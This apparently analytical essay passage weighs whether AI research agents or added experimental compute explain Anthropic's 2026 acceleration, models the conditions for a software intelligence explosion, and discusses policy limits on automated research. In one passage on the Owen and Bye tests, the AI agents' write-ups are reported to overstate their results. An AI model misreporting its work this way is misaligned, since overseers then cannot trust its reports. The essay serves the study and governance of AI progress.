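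In all of this work, research labor replaces experimental compute, as the case for labor requires. But several of these advances came after a larger run had exposed a problem. Wen and colleagues needed models with over a billion parameters to see how far Muon's gain had shrunk, and NVIDIA needed an 8-billion-parameter run to discover that SOAP's oscillations were dangerous. A very good researcher might have predicted both from theory, but DeepSeek's unexplained fixes suggest that theory is still well behind practice.

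Labs can also learn from models they were going to train anyway. DeepSeek kept one technique from its previous flagship unchanged in V4 because it had already worked there. The company also trained a smaller version, V4-Flash, with largely the same setup as V4-Pro and about a quarter of the compute. A model like this can be both a product and a near-frontier experiment. But a lab releases only a few a year, and if it changes many things at once, it can't tell which changes helped.

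The distance that labs have to extrapolate keeps growing. If frontier training compute rises 4.5-fold a year, a lab that keeps using the same amount of compute for each test must extrapolate 4.5 times as far every year. A test that uses a thousandth of frontier compute today would use less than a millionth in five years.

In a software intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips, this gap would stop growing because the largest runs would stay about the same size. The lab would learn more from each one about which small tests to trust, and AI researchers could improve the multiplier for a roughly constant scale. But their knowledge would be most reliable for designs similar to those already trained at full size. A radically new architecture might fail in unfamiliar ways, and the lab might still need a full-sized run to find out.

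## Whether AI labor or added compute explains Anthropic's speed-up in 2026

Anthropic's experience in 2026 is the closest thing so far to a natural experiment on research labor, because AI agents greatly increased the company's supply of it within about a year. The extra labor should have made Anthropic's models improve much faster if labor limits progress, but only a little faster if experimental compute does. The models did improve faster, but Anthropic was also adding chips, so the speed-up alone doesn't show which input was responsible.

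### How much faster the models improved

The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a news summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks between August and October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

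METR used AECI, Anthropic's internal version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that it may have fallen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

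The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. Adding the unreleased models makes that hard to believe and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A single jump would be weak evidence for the effect of AI labor, because Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research.

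Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which someone would need to separate the effect of labor from that of compute. Even the full evidence might not settle the question, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion.

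Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August 2026, the company reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had in mid-July may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

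### What METR credits to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably played a part when progress first sped up in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

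AI labor here mostly means people working with agents. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life."

Some of the employees METR interviewed described what had changed, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's article on the assessment. One researcher said people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones worked. Another said that handing work to Claude let them try many more experiments at once. A third said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code."

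These accounts suggest that agents had removed the shortage of coding labor and increased the demand for experiments. But the third researcher was short of both labor and compute, since coming up with ideas is also research labor. METR itself saw no significant bottleneck in experimental compute over the next twelve months, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no other obvious obstacle to further acceleration in that period. The interviews don't contradict METR's view, because an employee can be waiting for chips while the company is able to get more of them.

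### How much research labor grew

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and by May Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged. Anthropic elsewhere gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, but this makes little difference because output per engineer had been flat until 2025. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their quality.

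The timing of the rise in code output fits METR's account. Kwa puts code per person at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. But better models also write more code, so code output and benchmark scores would have risen together even if the extra code had not sped up progress.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could make research decisions. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether each suggestion was better than the human's choice. Suggestions from Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the human's choice 51 percent of the time, and those from Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of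 the time in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, a score above 50 percent doesn't mean the model has better judgment than researchers do. The improvement over five months is more informative, though it was measured by one Claude model judging others.

In another test, Claude agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so large experiments were still needed.

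Kwa tries to turn the eightfold increase in code into an estimate of researcher uplift. An uplift of 3 means that AI helps as much as making every researcher work three times as fast at everything. He assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and that agents help with nothing else. In a Cobb-Douglas formula with coding and other research work as the two inputs, the uplift is then:

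8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The elasticity of substitution, which here measures how easily coding can replace other research work such as thinking and planning, not how easily labor can replace compute, hardly changes this answer. If the elasticity is 0.5, researchers with fast coding tools move most of their time to other work. To have written eight times as much code in the remaining time, they must be coding about 23 times as fast, which frees a lot of time and gives an uplift of 2.75. If it is 2, they spend most of their time coding, so they need to code only 4.8 times as fast, and the uplift is 2.9.

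If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the range falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and he thinks the uplift from coding agents alone is probably above 2.

The argument's weakest assumption is that a line of AI-written code is worth as much as a line written by a person. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Correcting for the middle of that range cuts the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold, which gives an uplift of 1.6 under Kwa's simplest formula. Rush finds an uplift of 2 plausible, but he thinks Kwa changed his mind too much because of one metric.

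Employees' own estimates are higher. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Ryan Greenblatt considers a real fourfold uplift very unlikely in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. METR (2026) had also criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and its framing, among other problems. Cotra reports that by November, employees were informally estimating their uplift at about twelvefold.

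A randomized test avoids the problem of self-reporting. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours trying to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The speed-up over working without AI would be larger if Opus 4.6 helped at all. But agents are best suited to tasks like this one, where they can measure every improvement immediately.

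### How much labor the speed-up would need

Greenblatt models the speed of algorithmic progress as labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means experimental compute. Doubling that speed takes 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, times the labor if experimental compute stays on its old path, but only twice the labor if compute rises in step with it. Kwa uses the model to explain why Anthropic said in April that AI was still well short of doubling the company's overall pace. A 2.8-fold labor uplift with no extra compute would speed up algorithmic progress only 1.8-fold.

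Even that overstates the effect on the models. Their capabilities depend on effective compute, which includes training compute, and METR is confident that training compute didn't grow faster than before. Algorithms must therefore account for the whole acceleration. If effective compute is to grow at s times its old rate while training compute keeps to its old growth rate, then algorithmic progress must speed up by:

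s + (s − 1) × (growth of training compute / growth of algorithmic efficiency)

Both growth rates are in logarithms. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast, which implies that the ratio in brackets is between 0.5 and 1. The table applies the same range to other speed-ups and uses Greenblatt's exponents to calculate the labor they would need.

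| Overall progress | Algorithmic progress | Labor needed with no extra experimental compute | Labor needed if experimental compute rises in step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 1.6–1.8× | 2.4–2.9× | 1.6–1.8× |
| 2× | 2.5–3× | 5.3–7.4× | 2.5–3× |
| 3× | 4–5× | 12–19× | 4–5× |

Kwa's estimate of 2.5-fold researcher uplift fits either a 1.4-fold speed-up with no extra compute, which matches METR's result for models from all developers, or a doubling in which experimental compute rose about as much as labor did. AI labor alone could have doubled Anthropic's overall progress only if researcher uplift were well above Kwa's estimate and above what employees reported in March.

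That is possible, because Kwa's figure is for the second quarter and covers only coding, while METR's assessment ended in October. Cotra, who gives labor and compute equal weight, calculates that an uplift of 4 to 9 would have been enough to double progress at first. She thinks the necessary uplift may since have risen to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She notes that this is close to the 12 employees reported. But those reports are informal, and nobody has measured an uplift that large.

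Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. So either AI sped it up much more than he thought likely, or something else helped.

### Tadepalli's case for compute

Tadepalli thinks part of the gain that METR credits to AI came from extra experiments run on added compute. He calls this R&D compute, by which he means compute for testing ideas, not for final training runs. If agents make researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give the researchers more chips to test their ideas with.

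Suppose agents double research labor and the lab also doubles its experimental compute, so that algorithmic progress doubles. In Greenblatt's model, 1 percent more compute always adds about 0.45 percent to progress. That gain is now worth twice as much because progress is twice as fast, but 1 percent more compute also costs twice as much because the lab has twice as many chips. The benefit and cost of adding compute therefore balance again, so doubling compute was the right response. The same holds for any other uplift, provided the price of compute stays the same and the lab values each additional unit of progress equally.

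When labor and compute rise by the same factor, labor contributes 55 percent of the gain, measured in logarithms, and compute contributes 45 percent. Applying this split to METR's 80 percent, Tadepalli attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI labor and 36 percent to experimental compute. The other 20 percent remains unexplained.

A lab can run many more experiments without making its final training runs grow any faster, so METR's statement about training compute doesn't show whether AI labor or added compute explains Anthropic's speed-up. Neither does METR's view that experimental compute won't be a bottleneck in the coming year. Tadepalli thinks METR may be right about that because Anthropic can keep adding chips.

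### How well his assumptions hold up

The assumption about the price of compute is probably the weakest, as Tadepalli concedes. To run more experiments, Anthropic must either obtain more chips or take them from training and from paying customers. If each additional chip costs more than the last, the lab will add less compute, and AI labor will account for more of the speed-up. In Barlark's tests, AI's share reaches 80 percent only if the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5-fold each time the lab doubles its use. If labor and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75 percent even when that cost rises fourfold.

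Greenblatt's model gives nearly the same threshold, about 2.4, if the 80 percent refers to the gain that labor and compute produce together. On that reading, even a cost increase that steep would not fully restore METR's figure, because AI labor would account for 80 percent of METR's 80 percent, or 64 percent of the whole acceleration.

Costs may well have risen steeply in 2026. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI. Such growth makes it expensive to move chips from customers to research. But it also pays for new chips, and would have done so even if agents had been no use in research. Some of the additional compute might therefore not be due to AI uplift, which would make METR's 80 percent too high for a different reason.

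Anthropic might also have been slow to move its chips. But AI labor would account for 80 percent of the speed-up only if the company had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if frontier labs weren't reconsidering their allocation of compute every month. OpenAI's experience in August supports him. When its restrictions on Astra freed up chips, the company moved most of them to other models within a week. However, those chips were already being used for training, and reassigning chips that serve customers or buying new ones would be slower.

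The exponent on labor is less of a problem for Tadepalli's argument. He considers whether it might be 0.9 instead of 0.55, which would preserve most of METR's figure, and finds that implausible. Labs' spending suggests an exponent below 0.55. If it were 0.3, close to labor's share of spending at the two Chinese labs that published their accounts, AI labor would explain only 24 percent of Anthropic's acceleration. That estimate is probably too low, because labor's share of spending can understate its importance when hiring is difficult.

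Tadepalli infers the rise in compute from what a sensible lab would do, but Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check. Compute can explain an acceleration only if it grew faster than its old trend, because the old rate of progress already reflected rapidly growing compute. If R&D compute spending, which here includes final training runs, had followed the earlier trend in total compute spending of about fourfold growth a year, it would have risen 2.8-fold between an average month of 2025 and an average month in the first half of 2026. It rose at least 2.9-fold, from $4.1 billion in all of 2025 to more than $5.9 billion in six months. If Anthropic had doubled its compute in response to AI uplift, on top of that trend, the increase would have been nearly sixfold.

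This is evidence, though not decisive, against a large additional rise in experimental compute by mid-2026. Serving customers took less than a third of the compute bill, and if it took much less, research got more than $5.9 billion. Anthropic could also have moved chips from training to experiments within the same budget. From July to September, total compute spending rose to nearly $10 billion, more than twice the quarterly average for the first half of the year. That growth was faster than the old trend. Anthropic's published breakdown of its compute use covers a single point in time, so it can't show how much of the increase went to experiments.

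### What the speed-up says about substitution

METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought extra chips only because agents had given it more ideas to test, then none of the extra progress would have happened without AI, and it makes sense to credit AI with all of it. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have counted this way. But finding out whether compute limits progress requires estimating what would have happened if Anthropic had gained the agents without the chips. With Greenblatt's exponents, doubling labor alone makes algorithmic progress about 1.5 times as fast, while doubling both labor and compute makes it twice as fast.

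The distinction matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which Cotra says includes a threshold for progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration counts only if it plausibly comes from AI automating research, not from faster growth in compute or other inputs. It is unclear whether an acceleration that comes partly from chips bought for AI agents to use would count.

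The answer also determines how much evidence the episode provides about σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. If labor and compute both doubled, total research input doubled whether σ is 0.5 or 2. The speed-up could therefore have happened even if labor and experiments are close complements, in which case it would have stopped soon after new chips stopped arriving.

If experimental compute stayed on its old path, the same acceleration would be strong evidence against a low σ. The accounts for the first half of 2026 show little growth in R&D compute beyond the old trend, which makes this case more likely. Doubling the pace of overall progress requires algorithmic progress to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but with equal weights and a σ of 0.5, research input can never more than double, however much labor is added. At a σ of 0.7, the value Erdil and Barnett took from manufacturing,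 research labor would have had to rise 12- to 26-fold, so even the employees' informal estimate of a 12-fold increase would barely be enough. At a σ of 1, a 6- to 9-fold increase would be enough. The evidence against a low σ would be much weaker if the acceleration were only 1.4-fold, METR's estimate for models from all developers, because that would require only about a 3- to 4-fold increase in labor even at a σ of 0.7.

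## What follows for automating AI researchers

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. The estimate is consistent with a speed-up that will soon stop growing, but also with Anthropic being near the start of an explosion, in which each improvement in its AI researchers brings the next one sooner. Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions for an explosion from their equation for algorithmic progress, and those conditions depend on how easily labor can replace experiments.

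### When each advance speeds up the next

Their equation is:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

As before, A is algorithmic efficiency, F is research input, θ is a constant and λ discounts duplicated work. Each further percentage gain in efficiency is harder to find than the last if φ is below 1, and easier if φ is above 1.

Whitfill and Wu then suppose that a lab has an AI that can do everything a human researcher does. If one copy takes c units of effective compute to run, the lab's research labor is:

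L = H + A × I / c

H is the number of human researchers and I is the compute used to run AI researchers. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so once these far outnumber people, doubling algorithmic efficiency (A) doubles research labor (L). The stock of chips stays fixed, so the effect on progress depends on how much the extra labor adds to research input.

If σ, the elasticity of substitution, is below 1, F eventually levels off, and the growth rate of efficiency (dA/dt divided by A) becomes proportional to A^(φ − 1). That rate keeps rising only if φ is above 1, which would require ideas to get easier to find as the lab found more of them.

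When σ is 1, F equals K^γ × L^(1−γ), where K is experimental compute and γ is its weight. Doubling labor multiplies F by 2^(1−γ), and progress explodes if φ + (1 − γ)λ is above 1. For that to happen, the new researchers must contribute enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of ideas, even though experiments are scarce and some of their work is duplicated.

If σ is above 1, enough labor can make up for a shortage of experiments, and F eventually grows in proportion to labor. The weight γ drops out of the condition, which becomes φ + λ > 1. Ideas may still get harder to find, but scarce experiments no longer add to the difficulty.

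Suppose φ is 0.2, λ is 0.9 and γ is two-thirds. Then φ + (1 − γ)λ is 0.5 and φ + λ is 1.1, so progress would explode only if σ were above 1.

The same conditions apply if progress is limited by near-frontier experiments rather than raw compute, unless AI researchers keep getting better at extrapolating from small tests, which would raise that limit.

A lab can fail all these conditions and still speed up greatly. Forethought calculates that with σ at about 0.83, unlimited AI labor would make algorithmic progress about 30 times as fast. Suppose that happened overnight at a lab whose efficiency had been tripling every year, with φ at 0 and λ at 1. The lab would make its next 30-fold gain in about ten and a half months instead of three years. By then each further 1 percent would take 30 times as much research input as before, so efficiency would be growing at its old rate again, and growth would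 continue to slow. In an explosion, each doubling of efficiency would take less time than the one before.

Progress can also accelerate on its own for a while and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and expect one if AI is much better at improving some algorithms than others. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes that take equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduces the compute for that process to zero, training still takes half as much compute as before. Some algorithms also have little room to improve. For example, code that uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

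### How much progress research effort buys

The exponents φ and λ are hard to estimate separately, so researchers usually estimate the return to research, r = λ / (1 − φ). As long as φ is below 1, the condition for σ above 1 becomes r > 1, and the condition for σ at 1 becomes r > 1/(1 − γ), or r > 3 if compute's weight γ is two-thirds.

When Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting papers and their authors, their central estimates of r in three fields of AI were between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate for language models was 1.89, with a 90 percent interval of 1.07 to 3.21, and the estimate for computer vision was 1.26, with an interval of 0.73 to 2.09. The interval for reinforcement learning was 0.38 to 2.71. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, with r between 1 and 4.

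Taken alone, these figures suggest that full automation would set off an explosion. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which gives a λ of 1.40, above the maximum that Whitfill and Wu allow, and a φ of about 0. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to A^0.39, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

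If the formula held without limit, efficiency would become infinite two months later. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits, though nobody knows how far away those limits are.

Their calculation leaves out experimental compute. If compute gets the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill give it, the effective return is only a third of r. The central estimates drop to 0.63 for language models and 0.42 for computer vision, and only the top of the range for language models, 1.07, still passes the threshold. Using the same weight in Chan and colleagues' calculation reverses its result, so that each doubling of efficiency takes almost 50% longer than the one before.

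The estimates of r could be too high or too low. Chan and colleagues note that they come from a period when compute was growing rapidly, so they may attribute to researchers gains that came from larger training runs. But most estimates leave out progress in post-training. They also treat better AI only as an increase in the number of researchers, although one brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

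The public contest to train a small GPT-style model hints that φ may sometimes be higher than these averages imply. An April 2026 analysis in METR's *Notes* sorts the entries into human and AI contributions. A later METR study found that the average entry's percentage gain and the human effort behind it had both stayed roughly steady since January 2025. If a 1 percent improvement takes the same effort however good the algorithm already is, φ is about 1. A lab with φ near 1 would not slow down after a one-time speed-up, even with σ below 1.

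METR found the steadiness surprising, and it is weak evidence about frontier research. The effort estimates come from two interviews and an AI judge. Contestants can also borrow ideas from outside research, so improvements appear to take less effort than they would if contestants had to produce every idea themselves.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives a different pair of conditions for an explosion, which don't require AI to do all the research. It defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as the research output per unit of inference compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, human work on the remaining tasks becomes the bottleneck. If only capability improves, a fixed number of AI researchers is spread over more tasks. An explosion therefore needs a return above 1 on both.

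The paper estimates a return of 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of its simulations, a figure the paper warns against reading as a probability. Because the model leaves out experimental compute, even this result applies to a lab that never runs short of experiments.

### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues look for signs of self-sustaining acceleration in AI that still works alongside people. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if:

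return to research × effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the public version of the index METR used at Anthropic. Across existing models, capability rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. Assuming that better algorithms help as much as more compute, this means 4.5 points for each doubling of efficiency. They set the return to research at 1, since efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The condition becomes:

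1 × (effort gained per point) × 6.5 > 1

Each point on the index must therefore add at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so the upgrade would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

They estimate the actual figure by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's employees estimated in March 2026, the gain per point is ln(4)/16, or about 9 percent. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency would then raise research effort about 1.5-fold, but the next doubling would take twice the effort.

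The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it measures researchers' output rather than total research effort. If labor has a weight of 0.55 in research, as in Ryan Greenblatt's formula, the gain per point is closer to 5 percent. The employees were also describing Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, so the 16 points may not match the uplift they described.

But 9 percent is an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think that recent models have added more per point. By November, Anthropic's employees were informally estimating an uplift of 12. If that estimate and their earlier one were both right, uplift tripled in about eight months. If we treat uplift as research effort, that growth would exceed the threshold as long as the company's models gained fewer than about seven points in that time.

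The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. In the table, research effort still triples each year, but the rate of algorithmic progress comes from other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Gain per point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5× (frontier models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3× (their calibration) | 1 | 15% |
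| 10× (including post-training) | 2.1 | 7% |

If progress is tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, a gain of 9 percent per point would already be enough. This makes the conclusion that AI progress isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration much less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 percent makes it look. The threshold would instead rise if past algorithms helped mainly because training runs were growing, as in the toy model in which algorithms stall, because 6.5 would then be too high for a lab with a fixed stock of chips.

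Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the gain per point from spending. If a lab spends efficiently, the gain equals the share of its research budget spent on running agents, multiplied by a factor of about 0.15 to 0.3 that measures how far more capable agents can replace a larger number of agents. By the rough estimate given earlier, agents took roughly 8 percent of Anthropic's research budget in July 2026, which implies a gain of only 1 to 2 percent per point. For the gain to reach 15 percent, agents would need at least half the budget. But the factor comes from a 2023 study of much weaker models, and a lab that has only recently begun using agents heavily may still be spending too little on them.

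### Agents and experiments on the same chips

If spending on agents is the better guide, the feedback could strengthen quickly. OpenAI reported that coding agents' share of its research compute rose 100-fold in six months. The share can't keep growing that fast for long, because it can't exceed 100 percent, and its growth leaves fewer chips for experiments.

How much AI researchers would compete with experiments for chips depends on how many chips each researcher needs. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on attempts lasting up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. At that rate, Chan and colleagues calculate, OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, though they allow for a tenfold error either way. At their central figure, 1 percent of the chips needed to generate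 those tokens would run 200,000 researchers, more than enough to keep the remaining chips in use for experiments. The calculation assumes that expert-level AI will need no more computing power to run than today's models, which may be too optimistic.

The best split of chips between agents and experiments changes as agents improve. In this example, a lab starts with half its research chips running agents and half running experiments, and the CES formula gives labor and compute equal weight. The agents then become 100 times as productive per chip, and the lab reallocates its chips to maximize research input.

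| σ | Chips running agents afterward | Gain in research input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 3.3× |
| 0.7 | 20% | 4.8× |
| 1 | 50% | 10× |
| 2 | 99% | 50× |

If labor and experiments are complements, better agents eventually free chips for experiments. At a σ of 0.5, research input would only have doubled if the chips had not been reallocated. Competition for chips therefore worsens a shortage of experiments when agents are inefficient and eases it once they are efficient. The ceiling remains, because a lab can't give experiments more than all of its chips.

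OpenAI's experience looks like the bottom row, where labs respond to better agents by giving them more chips. That would be evidence for a high σ if AI already did most of the research, but in early 2026 agents were starting from almost nothing and taking over work from people. Their share of chips would therefore have risen even if labor and experiments were close complements. A continued rise after agents have taken over most coding and analysis would be better evidence for a high σ.

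### What agents achieve with chips of their own

All these calculations treat AI labor as a substitute for human labor, but tests that give agents their own chips show that the two still differ. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. The agents ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weak evidence that they could have invented it.

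METR's NanoGPT study measures an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which people start to achieve more than the agent for the same money. METR ran six long attempts to speed up the NanoGPT contest's training code, starting from a version that trained in about 86 seconds, and estimated horizons between zero and $3,000. Each 1 percent speed-up costs about $2,500 in human labor, so even a $3,000 horizon corresponds to a speed-up of only 1.2 percent.

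The agents had constant access to four machines with H100 chips, and experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a better setup would waste less on experiments but probably wouldn't increase the largest speed-up the agents could find. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise and disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, and METR thinks the contest's maintainer would accept about 70 percent of them.

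Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports a similar result from November 2026. Five models had 12 hours and H100 chips for each of 25 research challenges, and all five fell below the target.

Agents do much better on researchers' everyday tasks. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures in which the share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

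Such uneven skills limit how much a lab gains from adding agents. If people still have to do a tenth of the work and can't spend the time agents free up on it, a team can go at most ten times as fast, even if agents do the rest instantly. Moving people to the remaining tasks raises this limit, but how much depends on how well extra output on automated tasks can make up for slow progress on the others.

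More chips probably wouldn't have helped the agents much in the Epoch and METR tests, so the immediate limit on automated research of this kind is the quality of AI labor. The tests can't show what will limit agents as inventive as the best human researchers.

### Which limits would slow progress

A government that wants to slow automated research could restrict the chips available for experiments, the AI researchers or the size of training runs. The disagreement over σ matters a great deal for the first two. Suppose research labor has grown to 100 times today's level while experimental compute has stayed the same. With equal weights in the CES formula, halving one input reduces research input by these amounts:

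| σ | Half the experimental compute | Half the research labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 5% | 46% |

If labor and compute are complements, limiting AI researchers would do almost nothing until few were left, while limiting experiments would work well. If they are easy substitutes, the reverse is true. A lab could evade either limit by describing an agent's work as an experiment, or an experiment as an agent's work, since both run on the same chips. A limit on all research chips would avoid this problem. Halving a fully automated lab's research chips would halve both inputs, and so halve the combined research input, whatever σ is. Better algorithms would gradually weaken the limit by letting each chip run more AI researchers.

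If progress depends on near-frontier experiments, capping the size of training runs could unintentionally speed up algorithmic progress. Suppose a lab spends 10 percent of its R&D compute on its final run and 90 percent on experiments, which is enough for nine tests as large as the final run. If a government capped final runs at a fifth of that size but didn't limit the lab's chips, the lab could use 98 percent of its compute for experiments and run 49 tests at the capped size. Its next model would be weaker. Methods that help only in very large runs would also lose much of their value, which would offset some of the algorithmic gain.

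If raw compute is what matters, the same cap would increase experiments by only about 9 percent. The cap would still limit capabilities directly, because effective compute includes training compute. A cap on training runs is therefore more effective against AI that needs scale than against a software intelligence explosion, in which the largest runs stay the same size anyway.

Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks is a small example of limiting large runs while smaller-scale research continues. Such a delay probably sets progress back by less than its full length, because the lab can use the idle chips for experiments and start the run with better methods. A pause that also stopped experiments and research agents would presumably delay progress much more per week, but would also cost the company much more.

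*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* suggests slowing efficiency gains instead, because efficiency is the condition closest to failing. In the paper's model, reducing the return on efficiency by about 6 percent from the central estimate would prevent an explosion. But the uncertainty in that return is many times larger than 6 percent, so a government couldn't tell whether it had done enough. It would also have trouble enforcing a limit on efficiency gains, since a lab can hide a better algorithm far more easily than a data center.

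If compute sets the pace of AI research, ordinary economic policy matters more too. Cunningham and colleagues point out that better AI brings in revenue, which buys more chips, which produce better AI. Even small obstacles to selling models would then slow research by reducing the money for chips. Local opposition to data centers, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, would also slow research. These obstacles would matter less to a lab limited mainly by research labor, because it could keep improving its algorithms on the chips it already had.

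Chan and colleagues propose measures that would be useful under either view, including requiring labs to report how they divide R&D spending among people, experiments and AI researchers. They also suggest preparing ways to pause particular research workloads in data centers and to limit how much capabilities increase in a given period. They warn that a badly designed system could let a government hold back every company except a favored one. They want governments to prepare these measures in advance because an explosion would outpace normal policymaking. That reasoning also applies if σ is below 1, since in the earlier example a one-time speed-up produced three years of algorithmic progress in less than eleven months.
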